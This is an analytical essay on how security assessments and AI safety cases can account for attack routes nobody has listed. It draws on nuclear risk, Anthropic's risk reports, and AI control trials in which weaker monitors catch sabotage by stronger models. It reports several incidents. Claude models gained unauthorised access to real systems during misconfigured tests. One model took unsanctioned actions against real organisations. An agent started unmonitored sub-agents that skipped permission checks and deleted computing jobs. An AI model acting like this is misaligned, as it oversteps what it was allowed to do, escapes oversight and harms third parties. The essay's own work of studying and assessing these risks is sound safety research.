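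Firefox is the best-documented case. Its maker, Mozilla, fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. A forecast based on the 2025 rate would have been too low by a factor of about 17. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 flaws, and that an early version of Mythos Preview then found 271. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports a further 81 from a rival model.

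The sequence 22, 271, 81 doesn't follow a simple trend. A single release on 27 October fixed 167 flaws, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), and even if all 81 were among them, other searches found the remaining 86. An analyst who extrapolated from only the last two numbers would forecast about 35 more. The three models also had different budgets and search times, so they aren't equally spaced generations.

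The increase went well beyond Firefox. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities by 13 November, while another count found 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, an October article by Krebs on Security, reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year.

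Some of the growth comes from changes in how bugs are counted. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group many internally found memory bugs under one catalogue entry and now publishes an advisory for each. They warn that catalogue counts alone don't reliably measure security.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, by VulnCheck's count. If the number of flaws doubles and that share holds, attackers will exploit roughly 1,400 flaws instead of 670. The share is slightly lower for flaws found by AI. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that attackers had exploited about 1% of them, and that AI was so far helping research more than exploitation. Both figures miss attacks that nobody has detected, and attackers may take longer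 than a few months to use a newly published flaw.

### The backlog

Developers have fixed far fewer flaws than Glasswing has found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records, of which 217 (0.6%) were marked as fixed. Two months earlier, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes. Between the two counts, the records gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

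The 0.6% makes the developers look slower than they are, because Anthropic hasn't told them about most of the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) cites VulnCheck's count of 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to developers in addition to the 217. Developers have fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them by that count. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the records cover only open-source projects, so they omit flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products.

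The backlog adds an intermediate category to a risk estimate, consisting of unfixed flaws that defenders know about or that an AI model has at least pointed out. An attacker with a similar model can probably find many of them. The rediscovery rates from 2017 may be much too low now, because searchers of this ability were rare then.

### How much better was Mythos?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack (exploitation). On a combination of about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports a marked improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

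Epoch AI found much less evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in computing credits, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When Mythos Preview searched curl, a heavily audited library that several AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

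Even curl may still have had more than a few flaws left to find. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers have since rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a later Anthropic scanner, so up to 15 could be real, though possibly minor.

An attacker who is better at exploiting bugs poses more risk even without finding new ones. Two companies in Glasswing noted that Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity bugs into a serious attack. An assessor who looked at those bugs earlier might reasonably have dismissed each one as harmless, because only a stronger attacker could combine them.

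### Old flaws of familiar kinds

Nobody seems to have published the ages of all the flaws found in 2026. Mozilla released details of 12 Firefox bugs, chosen somewhat arbitrarily from a much larger number. One bug was 15 years old, another was 20, and fuzzers had missed another for years. Mozilla doesn't give the ages of the other nine, though it notes that outside researchers had extensively fuzzed the code around one of them. So at least a quarter of this small sample had survived years of testing.

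Mozilla found no new kinds of attack. It has seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and the published bugs mostly involve familiar problems, such as programs using memory they have already released. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is changing the types of flaw that people discover, but this is a change in the mix of known types rather than a new kind of flaw. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that AI-found flaws are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely.

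The search was also poorly suited to finding new kinds. Mozilla asked the models to find a bug in a given part of the code and build a test case for it, and it rated bugs as serious largely based on warnings from a tool that detects memory errors. The limit Böhme describes for fuzzers therefore applies here too. A few of the Firefox findings went beyond memory errors, including one that depended on how far one part of the browser should trust images from another. The models could therefore notice some problems the tool would have missed, but we would still expect this method to find no new kinds if only a few existed.

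The Firefox logs give better evidence on a defence against unlisted attacks. Outside researchers had several times escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with shared templates in its most privileged part. Mozilla locked the templates by default instead of fixing each case. The models tried this route many times and failed because of the change. This is a real example of Anderson's second way out, and it worked against a stronger searcher than its designers had faced.

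### Strategies nobody would recognise

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that listing attacks would fail completely against an agent much smarter than we are. We can't predict its exact strategy, for the same reason that a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Anyone who could predict those moves would play as well as the grandmaster, but even a weak player can predict that the grandmaster will win.

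Yudkowsky adds that we might not recognise the strategy even if we saw it in advance. A person in the thirteenth century who was shown the design of an air conditioner couldn't have worked out why cold air would come out, because the design depends on physical laws nobody knew then. He thinks the human mind is a likely place for such surprises, since it is complicated and we understand it poorly.

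Rowhammer is a milder example from computer security. A programmer in 1990 could have read every line of a program that carries out the attack and seen only that it reads its own memory repeatedly. But the attack is easy to understand once someone explains what those reads do to neighbouring memory cells.

If the argument is right, a more capable attacker raises all three probabilities behind the unlisted risk at once. More channels become usable, the attacker is more likely to find one, and the defenders are less likely to contain the harm because they don't realise what is happening. Multiplying three figures that were measured separately for ordinary attackers could then give an estimate that is far too low.

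Mozilla rejects the prediction that future models will find vulnerabilities beyond human understanding. It argues that people design software like Firefox in separate parts so that they can reason about it, which limits how complicated the flaws can be. That is plausible for a browser, but the evidence from 2026 hardly tests it. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be about as good as the best human researchers, so we wouldn't expect it to find flaws they couldn't understand. Mozilla also accepts that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to follow, and its argument doesn't cover attacks on the software's users or the hardware it runs on.

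### Limits that apply to every attacker

Some limits don't depend on the attacker's intelligence. An attacker who could try a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try every key of a 128-bit cipher. The secrecy of the one-time pad is another such limit. Perfect play in noughts and crosses always gets at least a draw, and Yudkowsky agrees that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a human at a game that simple.

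Limits of this type are most useful when they restrict the harm directly. Suppose an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work, take up a terabyte, and the only connection out of the building carries a megabyte per second. Copying the weights would take at least 11 days, however the thief got access. The defenders would have those 11 days to notice the traffic, even if they had never imagined the thief's strategy.

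The bound still depends on a completeness claim, because it assumes that there is no other way out and that the thief can't compress the data. But "no other way out of this building" is a much narrower claim to check than "no other way to attack this company". The 11-trillion-year figure, by contrast, doesn't apply to a timing attack. Limits work best for simple systems with few connections to the world, while Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for complicated systems that involve people.

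### Defenders with the same tools

A new tool that helps attackers find flaws can help defenders too. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, proved that under certain conditions the two effects cancel out. After t hours of testing and fixing a large system, the chance of a security failure in the next hour of attack is about

K/t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. If a new tool makes everyone λ times as efficient, and the attackers get it first, their chance rises to λK/t. Suppose the defenders then use the tool for s hours. The new hours count λ times as much as the old ones, so the attackers' chance becomes

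λK/(t + λs)

To get back to the original K/t, the defenders have to search for s = t(1 − 1/λ) hours. If the tool is ten times as efficient, that is 90% of the hours they had already spent testing the system. This would once have taken years, but AI models running on many machines at once might do it in weeks, which is a good reason to give defenders a new model first, as Anthropic did.

Anderson's result assumes that defenders fix every flaw as soon as they find it. Glasswing shows how badly this assumption can fail. Fixes take people's time. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that security fixes now take 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. Users also have to install the fixes, and many delay because an update might break something.

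AI can also write fixes, but not yet dependably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to fix six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. Few of the fixes blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without changing what the program did. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. Six difficult cases are a small sample, and later models may do better, but for now AI seems to speed up finding vulnerabilities more than fixing them.

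The result also assumes that flaws are independent, and a new kind of attack breaks this assumption. Banks had protected cash-machine PINs with special cryptographic processors for about 20 years when researchers published the first attacks on the processors in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that these attacks had made the technology largely ineffective. No attacks had been known earlier partly because few people were looking for them.

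People disagree about whether defenders can find every flaw. Mozilla believes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* accepts that the number is finite, but argues that each stronger model makes another set of harder flaws discoverable. AISLE is a security company with an interest in flaws remaining hard to find, but so far the Firefox results fit its view better than Mozilla's. Spring, who thinks the supply of flaws is practically unlimited, recommends putting more effort into distributing fixes quickly and building systems that can withstand a break-in.

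None of this helps much if the attacker is the most capable AI model. The defenders' best tool would then be the attacker or a copy of it, so they would have to rely on weaker models they trust more.

### Trials between unequal sides

Researchers can test the effect of a more capable attacker by making the defenders weaker. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs and try to hide flaws in them. The defenders had GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, and a small amount of skilled human time. They could have GPT-3.5 rate how suspicious each program looked and send the most suspicious ones to a person, or have it rewrite parts of the programs. These methods did substantially better than simple alternatives.

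A weaker defender can succeed because it decides what the stronger model sees and which outputs to check, and the stronger model has to attack without knowing whether a person will look at a given program. In *Ctrl-Z* (2025), Bhatt, Rushing and colleagues gave a model 257 sets of computer administration tasks and had it attempt sabotage while doing them. When a weaker monitor found a command suspicious, the system made the model produce new versions of the command and compared them. This cut the success rate of attacks from 58% to 7% and reduced an honest model's performance by about 5%.

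These trials are much better evidence about a stronger attacker than a test between equals is. But to score an attack, researchers have to decide in advance what counts as success. If the attacker used a strategy that nobody recognised, they would score it as a success for the defenders. The researchers could also study and prompt the stronger model as they liked, and it was no better than they were at planning the attacks.

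Repeating a trial with wider gaps in capability between attacker and defender shows how fast the defence weakens. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did this using ratings like those of chess players. A player rated 400 points below an opponent would normally win about 9% of the time. At that gap, weaker overseers succeeded 13.5% of the time in a social deception game, 10.0% when looking for hidden flaws in code, 9.4% in a wargame, and 51.7% in debates, where two sides argue in front of a judge. The type of contest made more difference than a rating gap that would normally decide the outcome, and defenders can sometimes choose the type.

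## How should a safety case or risk estimate count the attacks it does not list?

A safety case leads to a decision about whether to use the system, so the people writing it have to address the attacks that none of their evidence covers. Many leave those attacks out. They could instead estimate the risk from those attacks numerically, or design the system and their claims about it so that this risk matters less.

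### Completeness in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for critical systems, makes it hard to leave out unlisted attacks by accident. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the claim that deploying an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Safety case writers first build an argument for safety, then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and try to answer them. They record the doubts that remain and judge whether these are small enough to accept.

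A safety case breaks each claim into smaller ones and adds a side-claim explaining why the smaller ones are enough. For example, "the system resists attack" might break down into "the system resists attack through channel 1", "the system resists attack through channel 2", and so on. Those claims imply the first one only if no other channel matters. That side-claim is the completeness claim, and the safety case has to state and support it like any other.

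A defeater can be evidence that a claim is false, a reason to distrust the evidence for it, or a reason to think the claim doesn't follow from that evidence. The possibility of an unlisted attack is the last type. For example, the evidence that RSA resisted factoring was sound, but it didn't follow that RSA was secure. Authors normally answer a defeater by investigating it or by changing the system, but they can't investigate "there may be a channel we haven't thought of". They can only investigate specific suggestions, such as an attack through the power supply, and record the rest as residual doubt.

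The method's goal is a case so thorough that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". When a system faces skilled attackers, doubt about whether the list of attacks is complete can usually change the decision, so someone has to estimate how large that doubt is.

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence for a small fragment of a case with only 7 components, all of which have to hold. If the components are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. An overall figure of 95% then requires

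p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3% in every component. Adding up the doubts instead of multiplying gives almost the same answer, since 5% divided among seven is about 0.7% each. A case with 50 components would need 99.9% in each. Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to reach such figures, especially for judgements about the future.

Claiming that the list of channels is complete makes this harder. If the assessors are 90% sure that it is complete, they can't be more than 90% confident in an argument that depends on its completeness, however well they have tested everything else. Barrett and colleagues point out that the requirement might ease if several different arguments supported the same claim. But a second argument that relies on the same list would also fail if the list were incomplete.

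In a later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask the decision-maker to keep a register of what they don't understand about the system and whether it matters. They also treat a vague feeling of unease as a reason to look for a defeater. In trials of the method, they noticed that somebody could attack the assurance process itself, which a list of attacks on the product would easily miss.

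### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its analysts listed the events that could start an accident, then traced the equipment failures and human errors that might follow each one.

Part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in March 1979. American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years by then, so the study's figure implied at most a 2.5% chance that a core melt would already have happened. The study had included accidents in which a small leak drains away the cooling water. But it gave little attention to operator errors like the one at Three Mile Island, where operators misread their instruments and turned down an emergency cooling system that was working.

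The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now separates completeness uncertainty, which concerns what a risk model leaves out, from uncertainty about the model's numbers and about whether the model is right. Analysts may deliberately leave out fires or earthquakes to save work, and can then calculate a rough upper bound for their risk or show that they don't affect the decision. The commission doesn't expect a figure for unknown omissions. It relies on rules that apply whatever the calculated risk is, including rules that require several layers of protection, generous safety margins and monitoring after any change. A plant's owner can't justify removing a layer just by calculating that it contributes little to safety.

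Security assessors could adopt the distinction between known and unknown omissions now. An assessor who has left out bribery for lack of time should say so and give a bound on the risk from it. The rules for unknown omissions carry over less well because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, looks for what the engineers forgot.

### Anthropic's report of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, is an unusually open attempt to include unlisted risk in a safety argument for AI models. The relevant part concerns misalignment, meaning that a model acts in ways its makers would reject, so the adversary is the model itself. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how Anthropic divides the expected catastrophic harm:

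total harm = harm through eight named pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from misalignment that somebody engineered

The eight pathways include a model deliberately doing poor safety research, running itself outside the company's control, and interfering with government decisions. For the named pathways, Anthropic multiplies the probability of each type of misalignment by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that nobody would prevent.

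The second term is the unlisted risk. Anthropic's argument that it is low, called "Threat modeling is sufficient", takes up about two pages of a 186-page report, compared with nine for the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. As the LessWrong post paraphrases it, the company thought carefully about what could go wrong, and these eight pathways were the best it could come up with. The post's author finds this unsatisfying. Anthropic also lists four limitations of its overall argument, such as that models may behave differently because they recognise a test, but the possibility of a ninth pathway is not among them.

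Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a list of eight dangers, with reasons why each is under control, is substantial evidence of safety only if the list is a "held out test set". In machine learning, this means a set of examples that developers never use in training, because a model's results on its training examples overstate how well it will do on new ones. If Anthropic built its defences with these eight dangers in mind, their success against those eight is weak evidence that they would work against a ninth.

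A developer could get better evidence by asking outsiders to write, say, ten more pathways without seeing the defences, then counting how many the existing defences could stop unchanged. If the defences stopped nine, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would still run from about 56% to nearly 100%, and pathways that people easily think of are probably easier to stop. But a result of three out of ten would refute the claim that the threat modelling is sufficient, which nothing in the argument can currently do.

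METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

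A model's limited capability is a better reason for confidence about unlisted pathways than any list, because a model that can't do serious damage can't do it by an unlisted pathway either. But this reason gets weaker as models become more capable, while a good list of pathways might stay useful for years.

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, notes that the company did so mainly because of a recent incident in cybersecurity testing, and thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". The increase amounts to an allowance for whatever those arguments did not cover, although nobody outside the company can tell how large that allowance is.

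### The route that the February edition missed

The August edition also discloses an example of an incomplete list. AI companies pay people, often through outside vendors, to compare and rate model answers. According to the security blogger, Anthropic ran all of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models.

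The February edition had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low" without counting these platforms as places where misuse could happen. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also reports. Anthropic searched the stored conversations afterwards and flagged 62, not counting those from authorised red-teaming, but found no evidence of concerning misuse.

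The February edition may have been correct about every platform it considered. More testing of the filters wouldn't have revealed the problem, since the filters weren't running, but an inventory of everyone with access to the models might have. People inside the company could have reported the gap if someone had asked them, as with the pay-TV attackers who already knew about timing.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, argues that current safety frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. They typically let a company continue as long as its tests stay below certain thresholds. That is safe only if the company has thought of the right dangers, can measure them, and will notice in time when a threshold is crossed. February's rating is a small example of confidence that the evidence didn't support. Still, the criticism shows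 at most that developers haven't justified calling the risk "low", not that the risk is high. METR's reviewers thought the report's methods were weak but agreed with its conclusion.

### A worked estimate

An estimate that includes unlisted risk can be short. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that assessors want to estimate the chance of a particular serious harm within a year. They put the risk from listed attacks at 0.1%. They also think there is a 10% chance that a usable unlisted channel exists, a 20% chance that an attacker finds and uses it if it does, and a 25% chance that the defenders then fail to contain the harm.

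unlisted risk = 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.5%

The total is about 0.6%, and five-sixths of it comes from channels nobody has named. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while holding the others fixed.

| Input | Low value | Total risk | High value | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed risk | 0.01% | 0.51% | 1% | 1.5% |
| An unlisted channel exists | 1% | 0.15% | 50% | 2.6% |
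| An attacker uses it | 2% | 0.15% | 80% | 2.1% |
| The defenders fail to contain it | 5% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.1% |

The total is about 0.01% with all four inputs at their low values and about 40% with all four at their high values. That range is too wide to settle whether the system is safe enough, but the table does help the assessors decide what to do next. Cutting the listed risk to a tenth barely changes the total, while improving containment from 25% to 5% cuts it by two-thirds. The assessors can also replace some guesses with evidence, such as tests of well-maintained systems for whether a channel exists and rediscovery rates for whether someone else will find it.

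Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a much stronger attacker appears and raises all three unlisted inputs at once, to their high values of 50%, 80% and 100%. In that case the unlisted risk is 40%, and otherwise it is 0.5%, so the average is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 40% ≈ 4.5%

An assessor who averaged each input separately would get 14%, 26% and 32.5%, which multiply to only 1.2%. Assessors should therefore write out separate scenarios for ordinary and stronger attackers before averaging.

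### Reserves and margins

The assessors could enter the 0.5% as a separate reserve. Everyone can then see how much of the total is a guess, and a critic who thinks the chance of an unlisted channel is closer to 50% can recalculate the total. But people may choose the reserve to get the answer they want. If the limit on total risk is 0.5%, the assessors in the example could pass by lowering the chance of a channel from 10% to 8%, and nobody could prove them wrong. They should set the reserve before they know how much room the limit leaves for it.

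A regulator can avoid estimating the unlisted risk by requiring a wide margin. If society will accept a 1% risk, the regulator might require the listed risk to be below 0.1% and leave the other 0.9% for everything else. This rule is easy to check and hard to manipulate. In the worked example, the listed risk meets the requirement and the total stays within 1%. But if the chance of an unlisted channel were 50%, the listed risk would still meet the requirement and the total would be 2.6%.

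Safety margins work well for bridges because an unexpected load acts on the same beams as an expected one, so a bridge built for twice its normal traffic will hold an unforeseen crowd. In security, a margin helps against an unlisted attack only if the attack has to use up something the defenders have in reserve, such as time to respond. Timing attacks, for example, bypassed the margin that long keys provided.

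### Claims that expire

Safety claims can also have an end date. In the worked example, a 20% chance of use within a year means about a 1.8% chance within a month, so the unlisted risk for one month is about 0.05%. Twelve such months still add up to roughly the original figure. An end date helps because people learn something at each renewal, and because they must justify continuing again each time instead of waiting for someone else to justify stopping.

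Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was due to be replaced within three to six months, and the August edition corrected it. But renewal has to keep up with the technology. The August edition describes the situation on 15 July, and METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days later. A claim valid for three months from 15 July would have expired by then.

A claim can also be limited to certain models or attackers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its risk assessment for two models would apply to future models within a stated scope. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on 7 April and corrected it three days later, clarifying that some passages covered only problems similar to those it had already identified in the model, and "not all future alignment risks". The narrower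 claim is much easier to defend, but it no longer covers the risks that a reader might worry about most.

The same applies to theft of a model's weights. According to the security blogger, Anthropic designed its protections against criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. It says openly that they are not meant to stop states with chains of new zero-days, and that no other leading developer meets that standard either. This is more useful to a buyer than a general promise of strong security. But someone still has to add the chance that a state attacks and succeeds, or the estimate will leave out part of the risk.

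Developers must also be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If experts with extensive access can't agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, people may keep relying on a safety claim that holds only below that threshold after it no longer applies.

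### Layers and what they share

Another approach is to add layers of defence, in the hope that an unlisted attack that gets past one won't get past the next. But layers often share a cause of failure, such as a common supplier or an administrator with access to all of them.

In the worked example, the defenders fail to contain an attack 25% of the time. Suppose 5 of those 25 percentage points come from a shared cause that disables every layer at once. The table shows the effect of adding equally good layers.

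| Layers | All fail, if independent | Unlisted risk | All fail, with a shared cause | Unlisted risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 0.5% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 0.13% | 9.2% | 0.18% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.03% | 5.9% | 0.12% |
| Any number | approaches 0% | approaches 0% | at least 5% | at least 0.1% |

After the second layer, defenders gain more by removing the shared cause of failure than by adding more layers. Nuclear engineers learned this at Fukushima in 2011, when one tsunami disabled all but one of the plant's dozen or so emergency diesel generators.

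The gap in Anthropic's biological filters also had a shared cause. One setting turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged, so the record couldn't reveal that the filters were off. The security blogger describes another incident, in which an AI agent started other agents that skipped their permission checks and that nobody was monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone.

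Arguments can share a cause of failure too. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic notes that many of its other claims would fail if models did have strong covert capabilities. Someone who counts those claims as separate lines of defence would be overconfident, like someone who counts generators. Layers are still the most general protection against unlisted attacks, because a second layer can stop an attack that defenders don't know about. But to estimate how much layers help, assessors have to list the shared causes of failure, and that list can also be incomplete.

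### Limits on the possible harm

Defenders can also accept that an attack may succeed and limit how much damage it can do. The fragment that Barrett and colleagues studied takes this approach to novel cyberattacks. It relies on two claims instead of a list of attacks. The first is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the AI model offline within 7 days. The second is that no novel attack in the past has caused more than $1 billion of damage in the 7 days after detection. The conclusion is that damage from an AI-assisted attack should also stay below $1 billion. The figures are hypothetical, and Barrett and colleagues don't present the fragment as a strong argument.

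If this argument were sound, it would cover attacks that nobody has imagined, which no list can do, and it wouldn't depend on the first argument being complete. But both halves of it can fail. An attack that uses AI may spread much faster than earlier ones did, so the past may be a poor guide. Barrett and colleagues also include the defeater that staff might not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. And the 7 days start only when somebody detects the attack. Detection may be slow, given that the biological filters were off for eleven months.

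Taking a system offline also can't undo everything it has done. In the 2026 paper's example of a fictional robotics company, a flaw in code that an AI model wrote might already be inside robots that customers own. A limit on harm works best when the harm builds up slowly and stops when the system does, so it works badly for dangerous information, which people can keep and copy.

### Refusing to give a number

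Many safety professionals would rather not quantify their confidence in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain that confidence, in which 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. They also cite a study that found some proposed methods can give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values from their own method mean little and are useful mainly for comparing one argument with another. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a few months.

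These are good reasons to distrust a figure like 0.6%. The nuclear regulators also show that an organisation can take unknown omissions seriously without giving them a number, if it has strict rules about layers and margins. An organisation that has no such rules and refuses to estimate the missing risk is likely to treat it as zero.

Words such as "low" have most of the drawbacks of numbers and few of their benefits. Mowshowitz notes that nobody seems to have strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium", and is inclined to call the misalignment risk medium. Anthropic and Mowshowitz may disagree by a factor of two or a hundred, and readers can't tell which from the words. When Anthropic moved February's biological rating up by a step, readers couldn't tell how much worse the company thought the risk had been. A range such as "between 0.1% and 3%, most likely 0.6%"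 would be just as uncertain, but people could compare it with other ranges and with what happens later.

### Scoring old lists

Assessors can check how complete their lists tend to be by comparing old lists with later events. For a fair comparison, they should date each list, leave it unchanged, and record every later incident and near miss. For each event, someone who didn't write the list should decide whether the list included that kind of harm and, separately, the route to it. It also helps to record how much harm resulted.

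Near misses matter because disasters are too rare to count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed unusual events at reactors since 1979. For each event, its analysts estimate how likely core damage would have been if other things had also gone wrong.

Anthropic has published enough about 2026 to attempt a rough estimate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases and missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

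In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that its public models have, as is usual in these tests.

Reviewers can also find omissions before anything goes wrong. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that the February argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

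| Event | Had Anthropic listed the kind of harm or behaviour? | Had it listed the route? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters used models without biological filters | Yes | No |
| Models broke into real systems during misconfigured tests | Partly | No |
| A model acted against real targets in the UK test | Partly | No |
| An unmonitored agent deleted computing jobs | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI could speed up research before full automation (found by reviewers) | Yes | No |

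The "partly" entries are a matter of judgement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the test incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems that the company had already described in earlier documents, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness was known, but attacking unrelated organisations during a test doesn't fit any of the eight pathways. The deleted jobs are even harder to score. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake, which its definition of misalignment excludes, but it can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

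The people who write a list of attacks shouldn't score it themselves, because there can be disagreement about how to classify an incident. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for telling Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Under that description, the incidents would count as an ordinary security lapse and wouldn't lower the misalignment list's score. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the company later retreated from the letter.

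Five events from one unusually open company can't establish a rate, and none of them was a catastrophe. They are also a biased sample, because people write reports about surprises more readily than about attacks that a listed defence stopped. With more cases, we could use the scores to test a reserve directly. The worked estimate puts five-sixths of the risk in unlisted channels. If that is about right, we should find that roughly five in six harmful breaches at comparable systems used a route missing from the defenders' list. If only one in six did, the reserve is probably too large compared with the listed risk.

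Assessors could also use the scores to set the initial reserve. If unlisted routes had caused 60% of past harm, assessors would multiply the listed risk by 2.5, so a listed risk of 0.1% would give a total of 0.25%. This is a reasonable starting point for a system whose defenders are about as careful as those in the record. The estimate becomes too low once the defenders fix most of the listed flaws, because it falls in proportion to the listed risk even though all the unlisted routes remain.
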